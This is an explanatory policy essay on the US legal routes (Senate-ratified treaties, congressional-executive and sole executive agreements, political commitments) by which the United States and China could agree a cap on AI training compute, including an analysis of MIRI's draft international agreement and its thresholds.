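# Executive agreements and ratified treaties as fast routes to international limits on AI

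## The legal forms an international AI limit could take

An international limit on artificial intelligence is an agreement between governments to restrict some part of AI development in their own countries. The United States and China matter most to any such agreement because nearly all frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are American or Chinese. One simple version is a training-compute limit, a cap on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers using a very large body of data. Engineers can count the operations this takes, so two governments could in principle set a maximum in a written agreement and forbid anyone under their authority to exceed it.

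Washington and Beijing have agreed on much less than that. After a summit in September 2026, they announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that November that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

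If the United States and China decided to cap AI training, they would have to agree on the level of the cap, a way to verify it and the form of the agreement. It could be a treaty that goes to the US Senate, an agreement that the president makes with Congress or alone, or a joint promise with no legal force. The form determines who in Washington must approve the cap. It also affects how soon the cap would start, how easily a later president could drop it and how much China would rely on it.

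### Two meanings of "treaty"

Diplomats and American lawyers use the word "treaty" differently. Article 2 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A protocol or an exchange of letters can qualify if the governments meant to create legal obligations. The United States has never ratified the convention. *International Law and Agreements* (2023), a survey by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, reports that US courts and the executive branch nonetheless treat it as a fair statement of customary law on many points.

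In the United States, "treaty" usually has a narrower meaning, an agreement that the president ratifies after two-thirds of the senators present consent, under Article II of the Constitution. These agreements are commonly called "Senate-ratified treaties", although the president ratifies them. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Treaties and International Agreements* says that every binding American form has equal status under international law, so the United States would breach its obligations to China just as much by breaking an executive agreement as by breaking a Senate-ratified treaty.

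### The American forms

| Form | Who approves it in the United States | Does it bind under international law? | Is it law at home? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate-ratified treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present, then the president | Yes | Yes, where its provisions are self-executing |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Simple majorities of both houses, before or after the talks | Yes | Usually through the statute that Congress passes |
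| Agreement under an existing treaty | The president, using authority in an earlier Senate-ratified treaty | Yes | Depends on the earlier treaty and the agreement's terms |
| Sole executive agreement | The president alone | Yes | Sometimes, within the president's own constitutional powers |
| Political commitment | The president or an agency | No | No |

A provision is self-executing if US courts can enforce it without a further act of Congress. Other provisions still bind the United States under international law, so the country can breach them even though US courts will not enforce them.

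A treaty limiting training compute would need 67 Senate votes if all hundred senators were present, and even then it might not take full effect domestically. Lower courts have held that a treaty cannot by itself spend public money, and some have suggested that it cannot create crimes either, because the Constitution reserves those powers to Congress. A cap that exposed developers to prosecution, or paid for inspectors in data centres, would therefore probably also need a statute passed by both houses.

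A congressional-executive agreement rests on a statute. Congress can pass the statute before the talks, authorising the president to conclude agreements of a certain type, as it did in 2018 for sharing data with foreign governments. Or the president can sign first and ask Congress to vote on the finished text, as happened with the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Simple majorities suffice, although opponents in the Senate can usually demand sixty votes to end debate. This form is attractive for a training cap because one act could approve the agreement and also make the cap law for developers. Congress has used a statute to approve an arms control agreement before, the five-year interim agreement of 1972 between the United States and the Soviet Union on strategic offensive arms.

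Presidents also make agreements under treaties that the Senate has already approved. A defence treaty may provide for later agreements on the status of troops at a base, and the president can conclude those without going back to the Senate. No existing US treaty deals with training compute, so a first agreement could not be made this way, but later ones could. A cap set in 2027 would need revising as developers learned to get more out of the same amount of computation, and a parent treaty could let the two governments change the figure by a short agreement each time.

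A sole executive agreement rests only on the president's constitutional powers. Past examples include the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War and many settlements of financial claims against foreign governments. According to Brookings, the president may promise only what he can carry out on his own authority. He commands the armed forces, so he could plausibly promise to cap the military's own training runs. A cap on private companies would have a much weaker constitutional basis. Where the constitutional position is unclear, courts look at what Congress has done. Congress's silence tends to help the president, but it is uncertain whether a court would give effect to an agreement that Congress opposed.

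Some administrations have claimed a middle route. When Barack Obama brought the United States into the Paris Agreement on climate change without a vote, his lawyers argued in part that existing statutes let the government carry out the agreement's terms. A president who believed that current law allowed him to restrain AI developers could try the same argument for a cap. Critics reply that the power to carry out a policy at home does not include the power to promise it to a foreign state.

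A political commitment is a promise between governments that they do not intend to be legally binding. The Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 countries made pledges on borders and human rights, took this form, as did the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. A political commitment to cap AI training might be a joint statement that neither government will permit a training run above a given size. The drafters would need to make clear that it is not binding, because State Department rules presume that an agreement is binding if its text does not mention the governing law and nothing else shows a different intention. *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* (Hollis, 2026), by a former State Department treaty lawyer, notes that governments can conclude political commitments faster than binding agreements and can usually end them immediately. Breaking one brings no legal sanction, though it may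 have political consequences.

### Who chooses the form

The State Department usually decides whether to use a treaty or an executive agreement, sometimes after consulting Congress. Its guidance, the Circular 175 procedure, lists eight factors, and they don't all favour the same form for a limit on training compute. A cap would commit the nation as a whole and would probably need legislation to take full effect, which favours a treaty approved by the Senate. Past practice on arms control does too. An executive agreement fits better if the limit is needed quickly or is meant to be short-term.

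Another of the eight factors is the preference of Congress. When the Senate consented to treaties on conventional forces in Europe and on chemical weapons, it declared that it would consider militarily significant limits on US armed forces or armaments only as Article II treaties. A 1961 statute is more permissive. It generally bars the government from accepting such limits except through a treaty or further legislation, which allows a congressional-executive agreement but leaves a president very little room to act alone. It is unclear whether a cap on training runs would count as a limit on "armaments". A commercial chatbot is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, but if the cap also covered military models, it would be harder to argue that the statute does not apply.

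Courts are unlikely to settle when an international agreement must be a treaty. When opponents of NAFTA argued that it should have gone to the Senate as a treaty, a federal appeals court called the choice of form a political question and declined to rule. The ALI Adviser, an American Law Institute publication, describes the boundary as contested and shaped mainly by dealings between presidents and Congress.

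### From negotiation to entry into force

The executive branch runs the talks. Before an agency negotiates a binding agreement, it must send the State Department a draft text and the legal basis for it. The two governments then sign. In modern practice, signing normally settles the text but does not yet commit either side to the treaty's obligations.

For a Senate-ratified treaty, the president next submits the text to the Senate, which refers it to its Foreign Relations Committee. The committee can recommend the treaty, oppose it, send it to the full Senate without a recommendation, or do nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains that the process has no deadline and that a treaty, unlike a bill, does not expire when a two-year Congress ends. But if the committee has reported a treaty to the full Senate and the Senate has not finished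 with it by then, the committee must report it again in the next Congress.

On the Senate floor, a simple majority can amend the treaty's text, but the other country must accept any change. Senators then consider a resolution of ratification, to which they may attach reservations, which limit what the United States accepts, or understandings, which state how it interprets a provision. The final vote on the resolution requires a two-thirds majority. If it passes, the president may ratify the treaty, provided he accepts the Senate's conditions.

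Ratification is the formal act that commits the country to the treaty. In a two-party treaty, the governments usually exchange ratification documents, and the treaty enters into force, or becomes legally binding, on the date set in its text. China would have to complete its own approval before the exchange. For arms control treaties, the whole process has taken from months to many years.

Executive agreements can be much quicker than ratified treaties. A sole executive agreement may enter into force on signature, and so may a congressional-executive agreement if Congress authorised it in advance. Otherwise, both houses must vote to approve it first. A political commitment never enters into force in the legal sense, but it can become what officials call "operative" on the day the leaders announce it.

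Governments that want a full treaty can still start earlier in two ways. Under provisional application, they apply all or part of a signed treaty before it enters into force. An interim agreement is a separate text, usually with a time limit, that keeps limits in place while negotiators work on a fuller one.

### How often the United States uses each form

Senate-ratified treaties have become rare. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023) puts them at less than 7 percent of US international agreements since the Second World War era. Their number has fallen too. The Senate approved an average of just over 15 treaties a year between 1930 and 1999, according to the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and her co-authors, who wrote in early 2019 that the process appeared nearly dead. George W. Bush sent the Senate well over 100 treaties in eight years. Obama sent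 38, of which the Senate approved 15 while he was in office, and Trump sent one in his first two years.

The decline seems to have continued. In August 2026 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaties*, an online list with some gaps, showed only one treaty document for the Congress that began in January 2025. It was a legal-assistance treaty with the United Arab Emirates that Joe Biden had sent to the Senate, according to The American Presidency Project's archive.

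Most other binding agreements are congressional-executive agreements that Congress authorised in advance. Hathaway and her co-authors estimate that about 93 percent of all agreements get no vote on the finished text in either chamber. Agreements that Congress approves afterwards are even rarer than treaties, so a president who brought a completed AI agreement to both houses would be using one of the least common routes. No exact split among the types of executive agreement has been published, but the State Department's recent filings give a rough order. The department has cited statutes most often as its authority and existing treaties least often, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). It has relied on the president's constitutional powers alone for several agreements, including a security agreement with Ukraine.

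These percentages exclude political commitments. Hollis notes that 88 of the 311 agreements and instruments the department reported to Congress between October 2023 and March 2025, or 28 percent, were non-binding. The true share is probably higher because the reporting law exempts many non-binding defence and intelligence arrangements. A simple count also gives a minor fisheries amendment the same weight as a nuclear deal. Political commitments may already make up most of the important agreements. The Cato Institute quotes Hathaway and two fellow scholars, Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith, as finding that most of the consequential agreements of the last three administrations were non-binding.

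### What the executive must disclose

Congress passed the reporting law, the Case-Zablocki Act, in 1972 after discovering military agreements that the executive branch had made without its knowledge. The original act gave the secretary of state 60 days after a binding agreement took effect to send Congress the text, unless the agreement had gone to the Senate.

Amendments that took effect in September 2023 widened the duty. Every month the secretary must now give congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the texts of new binding agreements and of "qualifying" political commitments. A political commitment qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either committee asks about it in writing. The secretary must report each agreement or commitment after signature and again once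 it takes effect, and describe the legal authority behind it. The State Department must publish most of them within 120 days of their taking effect.

A training cap agreed with China would almost certainly meet that description, with two possible exceptions. The act does not cover political commitments made under defence or intelligence authorities, so a pledge by the Pentagon about its own models might never reach the public list. Officials must also put binding oral agreements into writing, but the Congressional Research Service finds no express rule of that kind for oral political commitments, so one made between two presidents could leave Congress with no text to review.

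The act requires the executive to inform Congress but gives Congress no vote. Compliance is patchy. The Government Accountability Office found in *International Commitments* (2026) that 90 of the 311 reports reached Congress late, by an average of 2.3 monthly cycles. It estimated that the department met the publication deadline only about half the time. The publisher of the legal site Lawfare has sued over late and missing texts, and in August 2026 a federal court allowed the case to proceed.

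### Speed, durability and credibility

The speed of a route to a training cap is measured by the time from the start of talks to the day the cap restrains developers in both countries. That day may differ from the date of entry into force. A government can act on a political commitment immediately, but a treaty may enter into force before Congress has passed the legislation needed to implement it.

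Durability is how long the cap survives, especially when a new president takes office. A state can withdraw from a treaty, which ends its membership, or suspend it, which stops performance while the treaty continues to exist. The Paris Agreement shows that an agreement made without a vote may do little to bind later presidents. As Lawfare recounts, Obama joined it, Trump announced withdrawal, Biden rejoined and Trump withdrew again.

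Credibility is how far each government believes the other will keep to the cap. A government that expects its rival to cheat has a reason to continue training in secret, so weak credibility can wreck a limit that both sides would prefer to keep. Credibility depends partly on durability, and also on inspection, which no legal form supplies by itself.

Presidents have withdrawn from Senate-approved treaties as well as from executive agreements. Past cases are therefore needed to test whether agreements that require more votes in Washington are slower to take effect and harder to abandon.

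### Why the window is a few years

Arms controllers have usually had time because missiles and warheads changed over decades. A treaty that took three years to enter into force still applied to roughly the same weapons. AI is moving faster, and developers hope to speed it up further by having AI do their research. In "Research acceleration" (September 2026), OpenAI set itself the target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Outside evaluators have begun to examine the pace of AI development. In November 2026, METR, which studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

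If developers can automate most of their research, a cap that takes effect in 2030 may come after the systems it was meant to prevent. US politics also limits the time available, because the current presidential term ends in January 2029. A treaty signed in July 2027 would have eight months to enter into force before OpenAI's target date, and eighteen months before a new president could reconsider it.

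## The case for a Senate-ratified treaty

Advocates of a Senate-ratified treaty usually concede that it is the slowest way to get a training cap. They accept the delay because China has better reason to trust a promise that two-thirds of the Senate has backed, and because they think a restriction this large should have that much support at home anyway.

### The vote as a costly signal

Chinese leaders cannot see what an American president intends. A president who means to keep a cap and one who means to drop it once China has slowed down would make the same promise, so Beijing learns little from the promise alone. Political scientists use the term "costly signal" for an action so burdensome that only a sincere party would take it.

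The legal scholar John Setear applied this idea to American agreements in *The President's Rational Choice of a Treaty's Preratification Pathway* (2002). A president who asks legislators for approval risks delay, changes to the text and defeat. Setear argues that presidents take these risks to show other governments that the United States is committed. He thinks this explains why they tend to take arms control to the Senate and trade deals to both houses. He also holds that the Constitution, Congress and the courts do not constrain the choice. That claim is too strong for arms control, because the 1961 statute leaves a president little room to act alone.

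The political scientist Lisa Martin (2003), in *The President and International Commitments*, derived predictions from this argument. If presidents consider foreign reactions when choosing the form of an agreement, they should use treaties for the agreements that offer the greatest benefits. Purely domestic explanations predict instead that more reliable governments will make more of their agreements as treaties, a pattern that should be absent if Martin is right. She tested both predictions on US agreements from 1980 to 1999. These data can show which agreements presidents took to the Senate, but not whether doing so made foreign governments trust them more.

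Suppose that winning the Senate vote requires effort *c*, in time, favours and political capital, and that the agreement is worth *B* to a president who means to keep it and *b* to one who does not. The vote signals sincerity only if *b* < *c* < *B*, so that only the sincere president finds the agreement worth the effort.

For many agreements *b* is probably small, because a president gains little from a deal he will soon abandon, but for AI it could be very large. A president who expected China to stop training while American developers continued in secret might hope for a decisive lead, which would be well worth some months of lobbying senators. The signal therefore depends on inspection. If inspectors would probably catch secret training, cheating is worth less and the vote becomes informative again.

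The vote also shows how much support a treaty has beyond the president. Yoo (2011) recalls in *Rational Treaties* that Barack Obama could count on 59 votes from his own party for New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty with Russia. He needed at least eight Republican votes as well if every senator voted. A later Republican president would then have to abandon a treaty that some members of his own party had supported. Senators serve six-year terms, and only about a third of the seats are up at each election, so most senators who voted on a cap in 2027 would still be in office when a new president arrived in January 2029.

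### Consent and the Senate's claim

The constitutional argument starts from the text, which describes only one way for the federal government to make an international agreement, a treaty with the Senate's consent. Edwin Borchard argued in the 1940s that this excluded every other way. Laurence Tribe revived the argument in the 1990s against the NAFTA and World Trade Organization agreements. He pointed out that the neighbouring appointments clause offers alternative procedures, so the framers knew how to provide them when they wanted to.

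Past practice counts against Borchard and Tribe's view. Congress authorised agreements on the exchange of mail as early as 1792, and lower courts have never rejected congressional-executive agreements. Yoo, who considers the exclusive reading too broad, has defended a narrower one, in which the Constitution reserves major military and political pacts for the Senate and leaves commerce and finance to ordinary statutes. A training cap would be hard to classify under his reading because it would regulate a commercial industry, which is Congress's business, but governments would adopt it largely for security.

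Another argument for ratification is democratic. A cap could close off the main research programme of a large industry for decades and bring Chinese inspectors into American data centres. One president, or a party with a narrow majority, might impose these terms on a country that mostly opposed them. A two-thirds Senate vote makes this less likely because it normally requires support from both parties.

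Louis Henkin, a scholar of foreign relations law, thought approval by both houses would be more democratic than approval by the Senate alone. Each state has two senators, so senators from 17 states can block a treaty that the other 33 support. A Senate supermajority is a better measure of agreement among states and parties than among voters. A treaty would have the fullest consent available if 67 senators approved it and both houses then passed an act supporting it.

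Senators have claimed the right to vote on arms control agreements, most clearly in the declarations they attached to the treaties on conventional forces and chemical weapons. They have an interest in defending that vote, but a president can't easily ignore them, because he would need many of the same senators to pass the laws and the budget that a cap requires. Foreign governments have sometimes wanted the Senate involved too. When George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin agreed to cut nuclear arsenals in 2002, a newspaper headline reported that Bush had won concessions and Putin had got a "formal treaty". Julian Nyarko cites the headline in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, a study of how long treaties and executive agreements last. It is slight evidence, but it suggests that at least one rival thought a formal treaty was worth bargaining for.

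### Who is asking for an AI treaty

In a post on 20 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called on President Trump to negotiate a "comprehensive treaty" with President Xi that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Sanders, 2026). He compared it with the nuclear arms agreement that Reagan and Gorbachev negotiated in the 1980s. As a senator, Sanders would have a vote on such a treaty, but his post does not mention the Senate or explain why he prefers a treaty to another form of agreement.

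The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, has gone further and drafted a treaty. Its researchers believe that anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods will probably cause human extinction. They published a first version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, alongside the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a revised version published that November, uses "agreement" throughout.

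People at and around MIRI have disagreed about whether to use the word "treaty". Some warned that national security specialists would think anyone using it didn't know about other forms of international agreement. MIRI's advisers thought "agreement" would attract political support more easily but would also sound easier to back out of. The book's team kept "treaty" because they wanted to ask for what they believed would be enough. Some of MIRI's policy researchers preferred "agreement", since governments often make a lesser agreement before a treaty. Others objected that the broader word might suggest a president could act alone, when AI companies would probably challenge him in court.

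The new title makes no difference in international law and would not settle whether the text had to go to the Senate. The revision also changed who would be in charge. The earlier version gave power to a new international agency with a 15-member council, which decided most questions by majority vote. Scher and colleagues give it to an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, neither of which can be outvoted. That might make the text easier for senators to accept, but it also makes deadlock more likely.

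### What the MIRI draft would limit

The draft measures training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication on numbers that may include fractions. The total for a training run depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they are and how long they run.

Under the draft, developers could train freely up to 10^22 FLOP. Above that they would need approval and monitoring, and above 10^24 FLOP, or a trillion trillion operations, training would be illegal. Further training of existing models would have a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach the monitoring threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the 10^24 limit. A data centre with 100,000 of them could pass that limit in less than three hours.

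This would be much stricter than a freeze at the current frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first of about 30 models to exceed 10^25. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale without an exemption.

Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low partly because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model that would once have required nine times as much computation. To address this, the draft lets officials change the thresholds and restricts research that would make training more efficient.

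To enforce the limits, governments would gather AI chips where inspectors can watch them. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days after the agreement takes effect. Companies could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. The schedule is not fully consistent, because an appendix allows two years to find the smallest clusters.

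### What senators would be voting for

Scher and colleagues do not say which American approval procedure they have in mind. If a president sent their text to the Senate, senators would have to accept obligations that go well beyond a numerical limit.

| Articles | What the United States would accept | Domestic law it would probably need |
|---|---|---|
| III and XIV | A US-China council that can change the thresholds and amend the agreement by consensus | Funding for the council and its technical staff |
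| IV | No training above 10^24 FLOP, and approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for runs above 10^22 | A ban that applies to private developers, with penalties |
| V to VII | Declared sites for large chip clusters, and monitoring of chip production and use | Powers to inspect and move private property, with compensation for anything the government takes |
| VIII and IX | Bans on some AI research, and interviews with researchers | New penalties and an agency to impose them |
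| X | Up to 20 short-notice inspections a year, and protection for whistleblowers | Changes to employment, contract and immigration law |
| XII | A right for other parties to disrupt prohibited AI projects, by force as a last resort | Perhaps little, since it mainly concerns relations between states |

Article IX requires governments to pass any statutes needed to punish prohibited research. In the United States, such a statute could face a First Amendment challenge. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made some nuclear information secret by default even when private citizens produced it, but they acknowledge that courts have never settled whether this is constitutional.

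They also point to two cases in which Congress passed laws to carry out a treaty. It enacted controls on companies in 1998, after the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and amended the Clean Air Act after the country ratified the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals.

Article XII would probably be the hardest article for senators to accept. It lets a party use sabotage or military strikes against a project to build superintelligence if there is credible evidence and other measures have failed. The other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions. The article does not exempt the United States, so senators would be agreeing in advance that the country would not retaliate if China struck an American data centre under those conditions.

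Critics might also object to the amendment clause, which would let the president's representative and China's change the text without going back to the Senate. That flexibility is useful when the technology moves quickly, but it weakens the argument from consent, because the limits in force after a few years might not be the ones that 67 senators approved. The Senate could insist on voting on major amendments and let the council adjust the thresholds.

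### The staged path

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt all this at once, and they acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. They outline one hypothetical path in six stages. In the first, the two presidents would jointly renounce certain uses of AI, including being the first to use it in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Both countries would start tracking chips and research. Next they would open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems, and warn each other before large training runs.

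The two countries would begin negotiating binding limits only in the third stage, while they tested ways to verify them. The full agreement would follow in the fourth. The last two stages would cover the work needed to make superintelligence safe and, eventually, its development.

The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 resembles a measure from the second stage. A president could take most of the early steps through political commitments, so even the most complete treaty proposal relies on faster forms of agreement at first. MIRI suggests that a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support could speed up the process. But the path has no dates, and it is unclear whether the Senate would receive a text before the current presidential term ends.

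### Does a hard vote signal commitment?

A difficult Senate vote might make an agreement more reliable, or it might only screen out unpopular ones. If presidents send the Senate only agreements that both parties already like, those agreements will tend to last whatever their form. In that case, China could still learn something about American opinion from the vote, but the vote would not make the United States any more likely to keep its word.

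Martin's draft paper *International Institutions* (2010) draws on a distinction by the political scientist James Fearon between "sinking costs" and "tying hands". A president sinks costs when he spends political capital to win a vote, which shows how much he wants the agreement today. He ties hands when he makes it more damaging to break the agreement later. A Senate vote clearly sinks costs, but it is more doubtful that it ties hands, since the next president did not spend that political capital and may not care how much his predecessor spent.

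Yoo similarly thinks treaties give better evidence of commitment beforehand, while congressional-executive agreements bind more firmly afterwards because a statute is harder to end. Oona Hathaway had made the second point in *Creating Strong International Commitments* (2008), on the legal blog Opinio Juris. She argued that if a president withdraws from a treaty, any direct effect it had in American law disappears, but a statute approving an agreement remains in force.

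Her point is weaker for a training cap, which would probably need a statute under either form. If the Senate consented to a treaty and Congress then passed a law against large training runs, that law could also survive a president's withdrawal, unless Congress had tied it to the treaty. But Congress might never pass the law. Edward Swaine notes in *Samsons or Methuselahs* that Hathaway has also warned that Congress may fail to pass the legislation a treaty needs. Without that law, China would have an American promise that US courts could not enforce against developers.

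How a president wins the votes also matters. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) finds that presidents with a dovish reputation can overcome doubts about arms control by making side payments to win endorsements from informed legislators. The president gives something up in such a deal, so it may still show that he is serious. But it is weaker evidence that the senators themselves believe in the treaty and would defend it after he leaves office.

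Nyarko's evidence that treaties outlive executive agreements fits both explanations. To separate them, researchers would need to compare agreements that had similar subjects and support but took different forms for some unrelated reason. If the treaties still lasted longer, the form itself would probably be part of the reason. Vote margins could also help. If the vote is only a filter, treaties that passed easily should last longest, but if the effort of winning the vote matters, treaties that presidents won narrowly after a hard campaign should last about as well.

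The most direct evidence for the signalling argument would be Soviet, Russian or Chinese documents showing that officials relaxed their demands for inspection, or cancelled a weapons programme, because the Senate had voted and not simply because a president had signed. Without such evidence, the argument is more convincing about the president who wins the vote than about his successors. It also assumes that he wins, and if a treaty stalls in the Senate, as SALT II did after 1979, China learns that the president could not get it ratified.

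## The case for an executive agreement

Supporters of an executive agreement want the international obligation that a treaty creates without needing the votes of 67 senators. An agreement approved by both houses of Congress would need fewer Senate votes, and the same act could make it American law. The president could also make an agreement alone, and it could take effect the day he signed it, but he may not have the power to promise a cap on private companies.

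### Consent by signature

Article 11 of the Vienna Convention lets states bind themselves by signing a text, exchanging documents, ratifying, or using any other means they agree on. International law leaves each country to decide who must approve the agreement at home. If the American and Chinese presidents signed a training cap that took effect at once, it would bind both countries from that day.

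*Treaties' End* (Hathaway 2008) traces ratification to a time when messages took months to arrive and a ruler had to confirm afterwards what a distant envoy had agreed. The term never meant that the Senate had to vote. In 1813, for example, Secretary of State James Monroe ratified an agreement with Britain on exchanging prisoners of war. China could therefore ask for formal ratification and still receive an executive agreement.

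Under Article 46 of the convention, however, a state can disown an agreement if concluding it clearly violated a fundamental domestic rule about who may make treaties. Chinese negotiators would therefore have some reason to check that an American president had the authority he claimed.

### Approval by both houses

Hathaway argues that the United States should stop using Senate-ratified treaties for almost everything, including arms control. Instead, the president would negotiate an agreement and then submit the finished text to both houses of Congress as an ordinary bill. She thinks this process would be more democratic and harder to block, and that other countries could rely more on the resulting promises.

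The democratic argument is mainly that a treaty bypasses the House of Representatives, whose seats follow population and whose members face election every two years. Hathaway found only two countries besides the United States, Mexico and Tajikistan, where many treaties automatically become domestic law even though part of the legislature has much less say over treaties than over ordinary laws. She also calculated that senators representing about 8 percent of Americans could block a treaty.

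To show how much harder a treaty is to pass, she ranked the senators of 2005–2006 on a standard scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Counting from the liberal end, the 51st senator scored 0.217, the 60th 0.343 and the 67th 0.433. A president who started with liberal support would therefore have to win over a senator twice as conservative on this scale to pass a treaty as to pass a bill by a bare majority. But most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so in practice a treaty often needs only seven more votes than a bill.

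A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so it can win a majority and still fail. By Hathaway's count, the Senate had rejected 21 treaties by 2008, 12 of which had won a majority. A joint resolution needs only a majority in each house. The Senate rejected a treaty to annex Texas in 1844, but Congress annexed it by joint resolution the next year, with a Senate vote of 27 to 25. Congress annexed Hawaii in a similar way in 1898. Although some scholars consider them special cases, these annexations offer a precedent to a president whose AI treaty falls a few votes short.

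The same vote could also write a training cap into American law, with penalties and inspections, whereas a treaty may have to wait for a separate statute. The Senate consented to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste in 1992, but the United States had still not ratified it when Hathaway wrote in 2008, because Congress had not passed the necessary legislation.

A vote on a finished text takes time. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) on American and Soviet missiles took a little over four months to go from signature through Congress and into force. Senators could also block the bill because they believe the agreement should have been a treaty, as Hathaway acknowledges. Forty-one senators would be enough, and the Senate has already declared that it expects to receive major arms limits as treaties.

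### Whether a statute makes the promise last

Scholars disagree about whether a president alone can withdraw from a congressional-executive agreement. Setear believes he can, as with a treaty. Yoo objects that this would let a president terminate a statute, a power he calls "heretofore unknown" (quoted in Leynov 2023). Hathaway argues that a president can end the international obligation by notifying China, but that any part of the statute that does not depend on the agreement stays in force.

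Congress can also restrict withdrawal when it approves the agreement. It could allow the president to leave only if China broke the cap, or require a new statute before he could leave. Hathaway thinks Congress probably could not reserve a simpler veto, such as a vote of both houses that never goes to the president. The Supreme Court rejected that kind of veto in 1983, in *INS v. Chadha*.

A statute that survived withdrawal from the agreement would still give a training cap limited protection, because a president can decline to enforce a law. In 2025 Trump repeatedly told the Justice Department not to enforce the act that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. Congress also might not always want the statute to survive. If the United States left because China had cheated, a statute that stayed in force would restrict only American developers. Congress could avoid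 that by making the statute expire with the agreement, but a president could then end both with a single notice of withdrawal.

The statistical evidence seems to count against Hathaway. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko analyses 7,966 agreements that the United States made between 1982 and 2012 and finds that treaties last longer than comparable congressional-executive agreements. Koremenos (2019) criticises his use of an agreement's lifespan to measure commitment, and an agreement can indeed end because it has achieved its purpose.

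The finding is also weak evidence about the form Hathaway recommends. Few executive agreements have had a vote on the finished text, so any difference between those few and the rest could easily disappear in Nyarko's averages.

### What a president can promise alone

Hathaway does not extend her argument to sole executive agreements, and hopes that presidents would make fewer of them if going through Congress were easier. The main argument for a sole executive agreement is speed. In a crisis, a president might have days to agree with Beijing on a freeze, and Congress could not vote that quickly.

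The US president's authority to make an executive agreement comes from the Constitution, which gives him the executive power, command of the armed forces and the right to receive ambassadors. Franklin Roosevelt relied on such powers in 1933, when he recognised the Soviet Union and settled some property claims with it. The extent of these powers depends partly on Congress.

In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had no power to do this. In a separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson described three situations in which a president might act, and courts have often used his categories since.

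| Position of Congress | The president's power | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| It has authorised the action | Greatest, because he can use Congress's powers as well as his own | A cap under an act that approves an agreement with China |
| It has neither authorised nor forbidden the action | Uncertain, and dependent on circumstances | A cap he signs alone while Congress is silent |
| It opposes the action | Weakest, and enough only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control | A cap he signs although a statute forbids it |

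If Congress were silent, the president's lawyers would look for a history of similar agreements that Congress had accepted. The Supreme Court relied on such a history when it upheld a settlement of claims against Iran, but according to the Congressional Research Service, it later suggested that this reasoning might apply only in narrow circumstances. Presidents have no comparable record of limiting private computing by agreement with a rival country.

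Congress can also dispute the president's authority when an agreement affects business. In March 2023 the Biden administration signed an agreement with Japan on minerals for electric-car batteries without a vote in Congress. *Sole Executive Agreements and Their Role in US Law* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes complaints from both parties. Democrats said the administration could not make free trade agreements alone, and Republicans warned that the next administration could ignore or abandon the minerals agreement. A cap on AI training would interfere with American companies far more than that agreement did.

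### The statute on arms limits

A sole executive agreement on AI could fall into Jackson's weakest category because of the 1961 arms control statute, 22 U.S.C. 2573(b). The statute bars any action under its chapter "or any other Act" that would commit the United States to reducing or limiting its "Armed Forces or armaments" in a "militarily significant manner", except by treaty or further legislation. An act of Congress approving the cap would therefore satisfy the statute. It would block a president acting alone only if a limit on private developers counts as a limit on the country's armed forces or armaments.

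There is a good textual argument that the statute does not cover a cap on commercial training. OpenAI and Anthropic are not part of the armed forces, and the phrase "armaments of the United States" suggests weapons that the government owns. When Congress wanted to protect private gun owners from arms control policy in 1963, it added a separate clause about firearms. Even if the statute does not apply, the president would still need some other authority to impose a cap.

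The opposite argument is that the cap would in effect limit which AI systems the armed forces could buy, because they buy much of their AI from the companies it would restrict. If a president agreed with China that no private shipyard would build a hull over a certain size, the agreement would limit the future fleet even though it left every existing navy ship untouched. A training cap could work in the same way. Its supporters might find it awkward to tell a court that limiting advanced AI had no military significance while telling the public that advanced AI could decide the balance of power.

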